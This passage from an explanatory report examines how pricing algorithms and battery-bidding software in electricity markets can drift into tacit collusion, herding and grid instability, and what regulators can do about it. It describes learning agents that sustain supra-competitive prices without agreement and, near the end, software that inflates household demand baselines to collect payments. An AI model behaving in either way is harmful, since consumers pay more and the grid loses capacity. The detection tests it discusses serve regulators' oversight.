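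The tests need not match perfectly. If the correlation between the two sellers' test prices is ρ, and both vary their prices equally widely, each seller sees its sales fall by 2 − ρ for every unit it raises its price. Both then settle at a price of 10 / (3 − ρ).

| Correlation between tests | Price |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 3.45 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 |

A correlation of 0.1 between price tests raises the price by only 3%. In the earlier calculation for 100,000 home batteries, a correlation of 0.1 in whether the batteries are discharging made the typical swing in their output a hundred times larger. These correlations measure different things, but the results suggest that a fleet can be correlated enough to trouble a grid operator without affecting prices much through this channel.

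The calculation takes the correlation as given, but in a real market the programs themselves produce it. For this reason, the online appendix by Hansen, Misra and Pai calls its version of the argument "almost correct intuition". In the full paper, the correlation comes from how the programs choose prices. Each program calculates the average profit it has earned at each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. These steps involve almost no chance, so two programs with the same experience make the same choice, which again gives them the same experience.

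Hansen, Misra and Pai prove that when two sellers each choose between two prices and demand has no random variation, both charge the same price from the third round on, and the share of rounds with the low price shrinks towards zero. They also ran simulations with 91 possible prices over two million rounds, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a joint-monopoly price of 0.80. The median price was 0.47 when random noise in profits was ten times as large as the signal, 0.64 when the two were equal, and 0.75 when the signal was ten times as large as the noise.

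Two variations show that correlation was responsible. When the programs instead tried a random price in 1% of rounds, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller copied the other's price, the median price was between 0.65 and 0.80, about what a monopolist using the same program reached.

The copying result is the best support here for the idea that herding leads to high prices. In the example with two sellers, if B always copies A, A faces demand of 10 − p and sets a price of 5. This requires B to copy A's own price; following the market price would not have the same effect. In a sealed auction, B cannot see A's offer until afterwards.

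The evidence from real markets is only suggestive. Hansen, Misra and Pai compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers for each of 830 popular products on Amazon. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1, and the two charged more relative to other sellers where demand appeared steadiest. This fits the theory, but the data do not show which programs the sellers used or what their costs were.

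### Coupling without joint tests

Programs can also become linked when they test prices independently and at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls this spontaneous coupling and shows how it works for Q-learning programs without memory of past rounds.

Suppose both batteries in the auction example ask a high price, and each program has learned that this pays well. Occasionally, one program tries a lower price, earns more and switches to it. The other soon does the same, and both now earn little. Because they use the low price in almost every round, they quickly learn that it is a poor choice. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates of it still reflect the time when both were charging it. The high price soon looks better again, and both return to it.

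To an observer, the low prices could look like punishment for undercutting, but programs without memory cannot punish anyone.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyse this in a game where two players each hold $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Each player earns more by keeping the $2, whatever the other does, but both do better if both contribute. If the programs start with identical estimates, they are certain to end up keeping the money only if they choose at random in at least

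1 − √((2 − g) / g)

of all rounds. For g = 1.2 this is 18%, and for g = 1.8 it is 67%. With less experimentation, they may end up contributing most of the time, depending on their starting estimates. More profitable cooperation is therefore harder to prevent, which makes 1% of random trials look much less reassuring than it did in the simulation by Hansen, Misra and Pai.

When the programs start with different estimates, the equations can behave chaotically. This behavior resembles the unpredictable market that Darius and colleagues describe, but it can arise with only two programs of the same type, neither of which follows a trend.

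The explanation is not settled. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024) argues that high prices among such programs eventually fall, and attributes their persistence to random drift in the programs' estimates, not to cycles. Banchio and Mantegazza themselves prove that the coupling disappears when programs update their estimates for all prices at the same speed, not just for the price they used.

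### How robust are these results?

More recent work gives several reasons not to expect high prices every time. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales and keep randomly varying their prices. If sellers ignore their rivals but never reduce these variations too far, prices converge to the competitive level. If the variations shrink too quickly, the outcome depends on chance. In three simulations with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price of 1.56, one near the joint-monopoly price of 2.08, and one in between.

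Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller earns more by taking its rival's prices into account than by ignoring them, whether or not the rival does the same. So a company would have a reason to replace the program that keeps prices high. Electricity traders probably have an even stronger reason, because much of their work is forecasting what others will do.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that prices rise above the competitive level when sellers estimate demand with a misspecified model and then set the price that looks best. It also tests this result in a model of the US rental market. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) shows that correlated price tests can instead push prices below the competitive level when sellers receive only partial feedback. The first row of the table shows how this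 could happen. If one seller lowers its price whenever the other raises its price, each overestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more.

Electricity markets have a different kind of noise from all these models. Hansen, Misra and Pai gave each seller its own random noise, which helps to make the programs behave differently. On a power grid, a drop in the wind raises the price for every battery in the region. Two identical programs that are already in step would both record higher profits, adjust in the same way and stay in step. Noise in electricity prices may therefore protect consumers less than the simulation suggests, although differences in the batteries' charge and location would help to make the programs behave differently.

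Commercial battery software is different too. It mostly forecasts prices and optimises against the forecast, so it can estimate what a bid would earn without trying it. But it can still make the same error, as in the earlier example where each of ten batteries attributed the whole A$5 price fall to its own actions. With the software now in use, this error is the most plausible way for correlated action to weaken competition.

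### Withheld capacity and the reserve margin

The argument also needs a link from high prices to a fragile grid. Suppose power stations and batteries could supply 600 MW more than consumers currently need. Colluding sellers withhold 400 MW of this spare capacity, and then thousands of car chargers start charging at once, adding 300 MW of demand.

| | Physical withholding | Economic withholding |
|---|---|---|
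| Margin the operator can use | 200 MW | 600 MW |
| After demand rises by 300 MW | 100 MW short | 300 MW left |

If the sellers have not offered the 400 MW, the operator has to find 100 MW elsewhere or disconnect customers. If they have offered it at a very high price, the operator uses the 200 MW of ordinary offers and then 100 MW of the expensive ones. If the expensive offers are priced at, say, €900 per megawatt-hour, consumers pay that rate for all their electricity in that period, but they have enough of it.

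With physical withholding, neither the withholding nor the simultaneous charging causes a shortage by itself. The withholding alone leaves a margin of 200 MW and the charging alone leaves 300 MW, but together they leave consumers 100 MW short. So the combined damage can exceed the sum of the separate damages, even though neither event causes the other.

The evidence of weakened competition concerns economic withholding. The generators in the Danish simulation chose only the prices at which they offered their capacity, and Eschenbaum counts battery capacity as withheld when its owner has offered it above the market price. In both cases, the grid operator could still have used the capacity.

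But a high offer can have the same effect as physical withholding if the plant is slow to start. If a gas plant's offer in the day-ahead auction is too high, the plant may not start up for the following day. It might then need hours to produce any power when the chargers switch on. It shouldn't count towards the 600 MW, because the operator needs the extra power within minutes.

Holding batteries back can even help the grid. Batteries respond within seconds, so an idle one with enough charge can quickly add its full output in an emergency, while one already discharging at full power can add nothing. Unsold energy also stays available for later. If a 100 MW battery sells 40 MWh less at 6 p.m., it can run at full power for 24 minutes longer at 8 p.m.

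The opposite happens when batteries collude by buying less. In the earlier example, two competing batteries stored about 67 megawatt-hours overnight and two colluding ones stored 50. If a power station fails at the start of the evening, the colluding batteries have about 17 megawatt-hours less to offer. An operator would have to know how much the batteries charged and how much they have sold since to judge the effect on security.

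### Can withholding make the swings larger?

Withholding could strengthen herding by making the price more sensitive to demand. In the earlier model of delayed feedback, disturbances grew if *ab* was above 1, where *a* is how much an extra megawatt of demand raises the price and *b* is how much demand falls for each euro the price rises.

Suppose *a* is €0.10 and *b* is 5 MW per euro, so that *ab* is 0.5. Sellers then move some of their capacity to much higher prices, and *a* rises to €0.30. The devices have not changed, but *ab* is now 1.5, so disturbances that would have died out grow instead. Collusion can make herding worse in this way, though a single firm with market power could have the same effect.

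High offers can also make the price less sensitive to demand. In the auction example, the price jumps from €60 to €150 when demand exceeds 120 MW and the gas plant has to run. If the batteries collude at €140, that jump is only €10, but the jump from hydro to batteries at 80 MW grows from €40 to €120. Collusion would therefore make prices more stable on evenings when demand moves around 120 MW and less stable when it moves around 80 MW.

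### Why herding can break collusion

Two older theories of collusion suggest that a turbulent market is bad for colluding sellers. Both are about firms run by people, but the incentives would apply equally to programs that respond to profit.

The first comes from Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms see the market price but not how much their rivals sell. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold more, or only that demand was weak. To deter cheating, the firms compete for a while whenever the price falls below a certain level, so price wars break out even though nobody has cheated.

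Suppose the two batteries collude at €140 until the price falls below that level, then compete at €60 for ten evenings. If chance alone causes such a fall on 2% of the collusive evenings, they collude for an average of 50 evenings before each price war, or 83% of the time. Trend-following traders then enter the market and make sharp falls more common, which raises the share of collusive evenings with such a fall to 10%. The batteries now collude for an average of only ten evenings before each price war, or half the time. The average price over all evenings falls from about €127 to €100.

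In this example, herding helps consumers by weakening collusion, but the price now switches between €60 and €140 much more often. Darius and colleagues could therefore be right that the combination is more volatile, even if herding doesn't reinforce collusion.

The effect depends on what sellers can see. In Australia, the market operator publishes every battery's bids, so a program could check whether its rival had undercut it. A sudden fall in the price would then be less likely to start a price war by mistake.

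Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) points to a different weakness, which is that undercutting earns more when demand is high, while the later punishment costs the same. So colluding firms may have to lower their price in a boom to keep each other from cheating.

Suppose two large batteries ask €140, have costs of €60 and normally share 20 MW of demand equally. Each earns €800 an evening, and undercutting slightly would earn it about €800 more. If two evenings of competition would follow, it would lose €1,600, so it does not undercut. One evening, demand for their power jumps to 60 MW. Undercutting would now earn about €2,400 extra, more than the €1,600 lost afterwards. To make undercutting unprofitable that evening, the batteries would have to ask no more than about €113.

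A synchronised rise in demand could create such an evening. But in this example each battery could supply all 60 MW by itself. If each can supply only 30 MW, both already sell everything they have, and undercutting brings no extra sales. Each then has market power and can ask for almost as much as the next most expensive plant without colluding. A moderate rise in demand may therefore break collusion, while an extreme rise lets the batteries charge high prices without it.

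### The nearest financial model

A finance study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), comes closer to combining correlated learning with collusion among trading programs. It simulates speculators that have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. The programs earn more than they would under competition, without agreeing or communicating.

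Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 model. In that model, informed speculators trade alongside people who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it. When speculators place large orders, they reveal what they know and move the price against themselves. If they all trade cautiously, the price adjusts less and each earns more.

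Dou and colleagues find that the programs sustain tacit collusion in two ways. When there is little noise from other traders and many investors ignore information, the programs learn to punish, as in Green and Porter's theory. Under other conditions, the cause is what the paper calls over-pruning bias, in which the programs give up too early on strategies that would have been profitable. Knowledge at Wharton describes this as a bias the programs share.

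Green and Porter's theory suggests that noise makes collusion harder to sustain, and in the simulation by Hansen, Misra and Pai, noise brought prices back close to the competitive level. In the noisier case of the model by Dou and colleagues, however, the trading programs still earn high profits because of a learning mistake instead of punishment. If electricity traders used such programs, herding might end the punishment without restoring competition.

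However, the colluding speculators do the opposite of trend-followers. They trade less on their information, so the price should react too little to news. An earlier version of the paper adds that the market can also become less liquid, so an order of a given size moves the price further. The speculators' restraint would not start a rush of trend-followers, but the lower liquidity could make a later one more damaging.

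The model leaves out important features of electricity markets. Its speculators profit from knowing what an asset is worth, while batteries profit mostly from moving energy between hours. It also omits the physical delivery of intraday contracts, batteries running empty and limits on power lines, and it includes a market maker, which a uniform-price auction doesn't have. The results apply best to firms that trade power contracts without owning a plant, and least well to batteries that bid in Australia.

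### How to test the connection

None of the simulations described so far combines herding, collusion and a physical grid. Roozbehani and colleagues leave out strategic sellers and line limits, while Seredyński and Tsaousoglou include both but keep demand constant.

A simulation of both herding and tacit collusion would need batteries that bid strategically, many home devices that follow the price, and a grid with line limits, reserve and a frequency that reacts to imbalances. Researchers could then test separately whether herding worsens collusion and whether collusion worsens herding.

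To test whether collusion makes herding worse, researchers would set the batteries' conduct parameter to 0 in one set of runs and 1 in another, keeping the weather and home devices the same. If the devices' demand swings more widely when the parameter is 1, collusion has made herding worse. Single firms can have market power even at 0, so the comparison would measure only the added effect of coordination.

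To find out whether herding makes collusion worse, researchers would need batteries that learn their own bids. In half of the runs, home devices would react to the live price. In the other half, they would follow recorded prices from an earlier run, which would vary just as much but would not respond to the devices. If the batteries learned to ask for higher prices in the runs with live prices, herding would have raised the price. The researchers would still need a forced deviation, as in the Danish simulation, to distinguish collusion from market power or bad learning.

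The combined damage needs a separate measurement. If Y is the amount of demand that the grid cannot supply, the part due to the combination is

Y(both) − Y(herding only) − Y(collusion only) + Y(neither).

In the example with physical withholding, the calculation gives 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100 MW, although neither herding nor collusion had strengthened the other. The experiment therefore has to record prices and demand swings as well as shortages. It should also do every run once with shared software and once with different products, to separate the effect of a common cause.

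Two changes in real markets could serve as rougher tests. After TenneT lengthened the delay on its published figures in December 2024, the fast swings became somewhat smaller. If synchronised action had been helping sellers keep prices high, their offers should then have fallen, after adjusting for fuel prices and weather. After Australia's disclosure reform of July 2025, batteries on the same software changed their bids at the same time more often. A researcher could run Eschenbaum's conduct test separately on the months before and after the reform to see whether the batteries also began to protect each other's profits more. But his data include only three months before the reform, and better information about scarcity could have changed the bids for reasons unrelated to collusion.

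## Which safeguards address these risks?

Grid operators have workable safeguards against synchronised action, such as random delays and limits on how fast a plant may change its output. Regulators have weaker tools against tacit collusion, because competition law generally requires an agreement and high bids often have innocent explanations. Some remedies for one risk can make the other worse, especially rules on how much market data to publish.

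### Spreading out the switching

Britain requires new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time before they start charging, stop charging or change the rate. Under the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, the maximum delay is 600 seconds by default, and the charger must allow this maximum to be raised remotely to 1,800 seconds. The driver can cancel the delay. It doesn't apply when the charger is providing fast balancing services, which a ten-minute delay would make useless.

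The delay is necessary because the same regulations require chargers to come with default hours that avoid the weekday peaks, and the evening peak ends at 10 p.m. Without a delay, every car whose owner kept the default would start charging at that moment. With 100,000 chargers of 7 kW, demand would jump by 700 MW. A random delay of up to ten minutes would spread this into a rise of 70 MW a minute, and a delay of up to thirty minutes would slow it to about 23 MW a minute, which ordinary power stations can follow.

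Random delays of up to ten minutes barely help a street transformer. The 40 chargers in the earlier example would still overload their 400 kW transformer, only about nine minutes later. Staggered tariffs work better. If the 40 homes are split evenly among four groups whose cheap hours start an hour apart, and each car needs two hours to charge, no more than 20 cars charge at once, drawing 220 kW. Each street needs a mix of groups, or its cars will still start charging together.

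Suppliers can't stagger a dynamic tariff so easily, because the cheapest quarter-hour on the exchange is the same for everybody. Since January 2024, Germany has therefore let local network operators temporarily limit newly connected chargers, heat pumps and batteries to 4.2 kW each when the network is about to overload. In return, the owners pay lower network fees. The 40 chargers would then draw 168 kW in total, regardless of why they started together.

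Ramp limits slow down each plant and would make it less attractive for Belgian batteries to wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour. Under the limit that the Dutch grid operators proposed, 20% of capacity a minute, an idle 100 MW battery that started three minutes before the end would reach only 60 MW and deliver 1.5 megawatt-hours instead of 5. To earn the same, it would have to start earlier. The limit would also slow batteries that have a good reason to move fast. One that wants full power for a whole quarter-hour would deliver about 17% less energy, because it needs five minutes to reach full power.

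All these effects are calculated rather than measured. The best field evidence that slowing the response helps is still TenneT's report of a modest, unquantified improvement after it delayed publishing its figures.

### Price caps and trading halts

A price cap limits what a spike can cost consumers, whether herding, collusion or a real shortage caused it, but it does little to stop collusion. Suppose the first auction example had a cap of €100. The two batteries could bid €100 instead of €140 and earn €400 each per evening, while undercutting to €99 would earn €780 once. The discount factor needed to keep the price high is (780 − 400) / 780, or 0.49, the same as without the cap, so collusion is just as easy to sustain.

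A price cap can even become the price that sellers collude on. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the AEMC, which makes the rules for Australia's electricity market, cites a study by Knittel and Stango in which US credit card companies' prices drifted up towards legal ceilings that were above the competitive level.

A cap that is too low creates shortages. On the colder evening in the earlier example, consumers need 115 MW, and the last 15 MW come from a gas plant that offers power at €150. If the power costs €150 to produce, the plant would lose money by running under a €100 cap. Australia had this problem in June 2022. After a week of very high prices, an automatic rule replaced the normal cap with one of A$300 per megawatt-hour. Many plants had fuel costs above the new cap and withdrew their offers, so on 15 June the market operator suspended the market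 and ordered plants to run. The emergency cap has since risen to A$600.

Trading halts act on herding more directly. Stock exchanges pause trading in a share after a sudden price move so that traders can check whether the move has a reason. A pause would break the loop that Darius and colleagues describe, in which programs buy because the price is rising. It suits contracts for next month's power, but a pause in trading tonight's power also stops companies from correcting their forecast errors before delivery, as an hour of exchange maintenance did in Germany on 12 June 2019. An exchange could instead reject single orders far from the last price, which would stop a runaway program while other trading continues.

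### Looking for collusion in the bids

AEMC staff say policymakers face a trilemma: waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may be too expensive, and banning pricing algorithms would forgo their benefits.

Work by Courthoud helps explain why collusion is hard to detect. Inspecting an algorithm's input data may not reveal whether it can learn to collude. Retraining the algorithm from scratch would reveal more, but a regulator can hardly ask a company to erase what its program has learned at great expense. Some methods need only market data, because learning programs sometimes try unusual actions and an observer can see how rivals respond. The battery software now on the market uses optimisers, which don't experiment in this way, so these methods would reveal little about it.

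Eschenbaum's test uses altered bids to check whether a battery passed up a profitable sale, so it does not depend on how the software works. Its main weakness is that an outsider can't see an owner's hidden costs, but a regulator with the power to demand documents can.

The regulator could also test a copy of the software offline, without retraining it. It would give the copy the same forecasts and the same battery as on a real evening, but tell it that the rival battery has moved to another provider. If the bid changes, the software was taking its other customer's profit into account. If the bid stays the same, the restraint has another cause, such as a forecast that exaggerates the battery's effect on the price. For a program that learns from its own profits, the equivalent test is to have a simulated rival undercut it and see whether it retaliates.

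The regulator would still have to decide which batteries to examine, and a screening test produces false alarms. Suppose 2 of every 100 pairs collude, and the screen flags 90% of colluding pairs and 5% of honest ones. It would flag about seven of every 100 pairs, and about five of those seven would be honest. The regulator could use these results to choose whom to question, but they would be far too weak to justify a fine.

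Even a clear result might not lead to a penalty. AEMC's staff point out that the Australian rules prohibit false or misleading bids but let a generator change its bid based on sincere expectations, even unreasonable ones.

### Counting providers as well as owners

Competition authorities usually calculate the concentration index, the sum of squared market shares, by owner. If ten owners each have a tenth of a region's battery capacity, the index is 0.10. If six of them use one provider's bidding product and the other four use another's, the index by provider is 0.52, close to the 0.50 of a market with two equal sellers.

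The right figure depends on the software. The market has ten competitors if each battery's bid serves only its owner, but two if each provider's bids maximise the joint profit of all its customers. A high index calculated by provider is therefore a reason to run the altered-bid test. The effect Eschenbaum found became clear once a provider had more than about 30% of the battery capacity offered near the market price, and a regulator could use a similar threshold to decide when to investigate. The regulator would have to measure that share hourly, since a provider with 20% of the installed capacity may have 50% of the capacity on offer at 8 p.m.

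Almost no data exist for such a count, so Eschenbaum had to match batteries to software by hand. Requiring the operator of every large battery to register its bidding software and report any change of provider would cost little and make the rest of the monitoring possible.

### How much should operators publish?

AEMC's staff recommend publishing only the minimum information that helps generators bid more efficiently. They warn operators against releasing anything that could help generators predict a rival's prices or learn how much electricity that rival can store or generate.

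In Australia, by contrast, the Commission had already made a rule earlier in 2024 requiring the market operator to publish each region's combined battery charge from July 2025. Eschenbaum's data suggest that the reform helped battery owners use their stored energy better, but it may also have made rivals on the same software act more alike.

Herding and collusion depend partly on different data. Overshoot in a balancing market depends on how quickly companies learn the state of the whole grid, while retaliation depends on how well a seller can see a particular rival's actions. An operator can therefore publish the total imbalance within seconds and hold back individual bids for weeks. The owner of battery A can infer little from the total about whether battery B undercut it last night, so publishing the total quickly should hardly help the two collude.

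Combined battery charge falls between these two kinds of data. The total reveals little about any one owner in a region with ten, but if there are only two and the published total is 150 megawatt-hours, an owner with 60 knows that its rival has 90. A software provider that runs most of a region's batteries could also work out how much charge the rest hold, if its contracts let it pool its customers' data. Publishing the total is therefore safest in the regions with the most providers, where bidders are also least able to work it out themselves.

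Delaying the publication of bids is a limited remedy, because sellers who bid every day are patient enough to sustain a high price even if they notice undercutting 30 days late. The delay probably does more to stop programs from learning to collude, because a program can't easily connect tonight's low price with something its rival did a month ago. Researchers can still test the bids after publication.

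Withholding the imbalance figures has a clearer drawback, because companies that want to help the grid then act on old information, as they did during the Dutch swings. TenneT accepted this because it feared abuse, while Belgium chose to publish the figures quickly and admit only companies with physical plants.

### Responsive consumers

AEMC's staff also want demand to respond more to prices, because sellers gain less from raising prices if customers then buy less. Suppose consumers in the first auction example cut their demand from 100 to 90 MW when the price exceeds €100. The batteries' power can still be offered at €140, but each battery then sells only 5 MW and earns €400 instead of €800. According to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*, the paper predicts that the rapid growth of home batteries will partly offset the problem.

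The same batteries could make synchronised action worse, because each one adds to the delayed response that can make a market unstable. Letting consumers' devices bid in the auction would remove the delay. AEMC's staff mention a reform, being prepared at the time, to include price-responsive devices in the market operator's dispatch. The reform would let the operator plan for these devices and still weaken the sellers' position.

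### Would more providers help?

A wider mix of software should reduce both risks, but most of the benefit comes from the first few providers. Suppose the actions of two home batteries have a correlation of 0.5 if they run the same software and 0.1 if they don't, because all of them still see the same prices and weather. For 100,000 batteries of 5 kW, split equally between providers, the typical swing in their total output is:

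| Number of providers | Average correlation | Typical swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 177 MW |
| 2 | 0.30 | 137 MW |
| 5 | 0.18 | 106 MW |
| 10 | 0.14 | 94 MW |
| Very many | 0.10 | 79 MW |

Going from one provider to five cuts the swing by 40%. Doubling that to ten cuts it by only another 12%, and the part caused by common prices remains however many providers there are. For collusion through shared software, four equal providers would each have a 25% share, which is already below Eschenbaum's 30%.

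These figures are based on the assumption that different products behave differently. The language models that Ross and colleagues tested made correlated mistakes even when they came from different companies. In Lee's simulated markets, which models the sellers used mattered more than whether they used a mix. Ten providers that buy the same price forecast may act like a single provider when that forecast is wrong.

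Variety also has drawbacks. Each provider has to build its own forecasts and security, and a regulator has more products to examine. Owners who give up the best product to avoid concentration may earn less and serve the grid less well. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations of a working grid in which overall performance began to slip as more grid operators acquired AI, because operators without it struggled to understand and respond to the others' unexpected actions. The simulations mixed operators with and without AI rather than operators using different AI products, so they apply mainly to a period when some companies have much better software than others.

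The ability to switch suppliers or operating modes may be the cheapest form of variety. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) gives the example of one cloud company that supports the optimisation software of both the grid operator and large generators, so that a single failure spreads to all of them. It recommends software that owners can move between suppliers, and a fallback to simpler, less autonomous operation. A battery that falls back on a fixed schedule earns less for a few hours but doesn't fail with the others.

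### Why independent learning escapes competition law

EU competition law forbids agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", which the Court of Justice defined in 1972 as knowingly substituting practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Companies may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or will probably do. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is a contract, combination or conspiracy. Two programs that separately learn to set a price of €140 have only adapted to each other, without anyone communicating, and the managers may not know how their programs arrived at the price.

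Liability is easier to establish when people knowingly rely on a common system. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes the Eturas case, in which the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that Lithuanian travel agents could be liable if they knew their shared booking platform capped discounts at 3%. In the same year, the British competition authority, the CMA, found that two poster sellers had broken the law by using repricing software to carry out an agreement not to undercut each other. In both cases the evidence concerned what people knew or had agreed.

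The US Justice Department takes a similar line. In a speech on 14 May 2026 entitled "Old Crime, New Code", Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that "software cannot launder collusion". According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, he raised three questions about prices set by AI:

1. What is the agreement? Many AI providers train their models on what customers enter, which could make the model a hub between competitors.
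2. Who had the intent? What counts is what people knew and did with that knowledge, not who wrote the code.
3. Are such cases illegal in themselves, without proof of harm? Glad's answer was that the classification follows the conduct and doesn't change because the software is newer.

He added that he was not previewing a theory for future charges. His example was RealPage, the rent software company, which settled a civil suit by agreeing to make its pricing outputs less detailed and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The application to power trading comes from the law firm, which offers compliance advice to energy companies.

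Glad's approach would cover a bidding service that used one battery owner's private data to set a competitor's bids. It would be harder to apply to a provider whose optimiser merely overestimates each battery's effect on the price, even though consumers would pay the same. It does not cover independent programs that learn to retaliate, unless there was some agreement.

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) accepts that profit-maximising AI might learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. It notes that the British authority can use a market investigation to remedy the effects without establishing any common understanding. The briefing on Mondaq adds that the remedies can include ordering a company to sell parts of its business. Market investigations are forward-looking and don't punish anyone, so they suit cases in which nobody did anything wrong.

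The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* describes a government proposal to replace market investigations with a single-phase review. Sector regulators, including the energy regulator Ofgem, can currently refer markets for investigation themselves. Under the proposal, they could only recommend a review to the CMA.

The CMA's advice to companies is more modest. Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* says it advises them to make sure their pricing tools neither use nor reveal sensitive information, and to be cautious about using the same tool as a competitor. A battery owner in Queensland or Victoria would find it hard to follow the advice about shared tools without giving up the region's most widely used product.

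### The EU's rules for trading algorithms and AI

REMIT, the EU regulation on wholesale energy market integrity, can apply where competition law does not. Its ban on market manipulation covers orders that secure a price at an artificial level, even if one company acts alone, unless the company shows a legitimate reason and follows accepted market practice. Withholding capacity can count as manipulation. It is hard to prove that a battery's price was artificial, because its true cost includes the value of selling the energy later.

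The 2024 revision of REMIT added duties for companies that trade by algorithm. They must

- have risk controls, trading limits and enough system capacity to prevent erroneous orders and disorderly markets;
- test and monitor their systems and plan for failures;
- notify their national regulator and ACER that they trade by algorithm;
- keep records, and describe their strategies, limits and controls if the regulator asks.

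These duties are suited to catching a program that malfunctions, such as one that floods the exchange with orders or keeps selling into a falling market. A program that works as designed and has learned not to undercut its rival could pass every check. The regulator's right to ask about strategies is more useful against collusion, if the company understands its program's strategy. The duties also cover only wholesale trading. Home batteries that follow a tariff send no orders to an exchange, so nobody has to test what happens when a hundred thousand of them switch at the same time.

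The EU's AI Act does not close that gap, because much of the software in this field falls outside it. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, and providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. But its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people directly and that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An autobidder exists to earn money, so it probably does not count as a safety component, even if its failure could disturb the grid. The Act also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, although grids respond to a fixed rule and a neural network in the same way. The European Commission's guidelines place some optimisation software outside the Act's definition of AI as well.

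The duties for the systems it does cover were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

### The regulators' positions

AEMC's paper is, by its own description, internal staff research, though press accounts have presented it as a regulator's warning. Its recommendation that the Commission set up a working group with Australia's competition authority and energy regulator is therefore staff advice, not a Commission decision. WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) reports that the paper dates from July 2024 but became public only in September 2025. The paper therefore predates both the start of the disclosure reform and Eschenbaum's evidence, and its case is based on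 theory, simulations and studies of petrol stations.

In an earlier consultation, Ofgem said it was concerned that AI could enable collusion among energy companies, according to City AM's *Ofgem*. It has so far responded with guidance. The second version of Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) complements but doesn't replace existing legal duties. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes further good-practice guidance on how companies should check their AI. Such guidance can improve individual products, but a fleet of them can be dangerous even if each passes its own test.

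### The Yu review

Britain's most direct official treatment of these risks is *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review by Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy. The government published it on 8 September 2026. Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) says the work draws on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 expert interviews, so the review's warnings rest more on expert opinion than on market data. The review favours wider use of AI, and one of its four groups of recommendations concerns governance for increasingly autonomous systems.

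ifeng's *AI蓄意偷电* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes two of the review's warnings. One is tacit collusion among independent AI agents, which the review considers hard to detect and very hard to prosecute under existing law. It calls on the CMA and Ofgem to build up the ability to monitor algorithms before the problem appears, because waiting for evidence might be too late.

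The other warning concerns the Demand Flexibility Service, through which the grid operator pays households to use less electricity when supply is tight. The payment depends on how far a household's use falls below its baseline, which is calculated from its past use. If the operator usually calls on the service at 7 p.m., software can raise the baseline by making a heat pump or battery use extra power at that hour on ordinary days.

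Suppose a home normally uses 1 kilowatt-hour between 7 and 8 p.m., and its software adds 2 more by charging a battery on each of the ten days that determine the baseline. On the day of the event, the home uses its normal 1 kilowatt-hour and appears to have saved 2. At £1 per kilowatt-hour, it earns £2 without cutting its normal use. If charging in the evening costs 10 pence more per kilowatt-hour than charging at night, the ten days of extra use cost £2, so the home breaks even after one event and makes a profit if there is a second.

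Each home gains from this by itself, so it is neither collusion nor herding. But if 100,000 homes run the same software, they add 200 MW of demand at 7 p.m. on ordinary days, when the grid is often already under strain. People used this trick long before AI. A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, ran its own generator less while its baseline was being set, and in 2013 it settled with the US energy regulator for a $10 million penalty. The review warns that software can do the same thing quickly, continuously and in many homes. The operator could make inflating baselines unprofitable by comparing each home with similar homes outside the scheme, or by varying the hour of the events so that software can't predict which baseline to inflate.

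The government has not yet answered the review's recommendations. Its *Vision*, published on the same day, says that a future AI for Clean Energy Strategy will be the main response and will consider changes to funding, legislation or regulation. *Vision* recognises some of the same dangers, including a local price anomaly caused by hundreds of agents responding to the same signal at once, and the risk that a few providers may come to dominate. It suggests introducing autonomy in stages, including "shadow operation", in which an AI system runs alongside the existing controls before it takes over any responsibility. It also asks the industry how to test the behaviour of the whole system as well as each application, with responses due by 6 November 2026.
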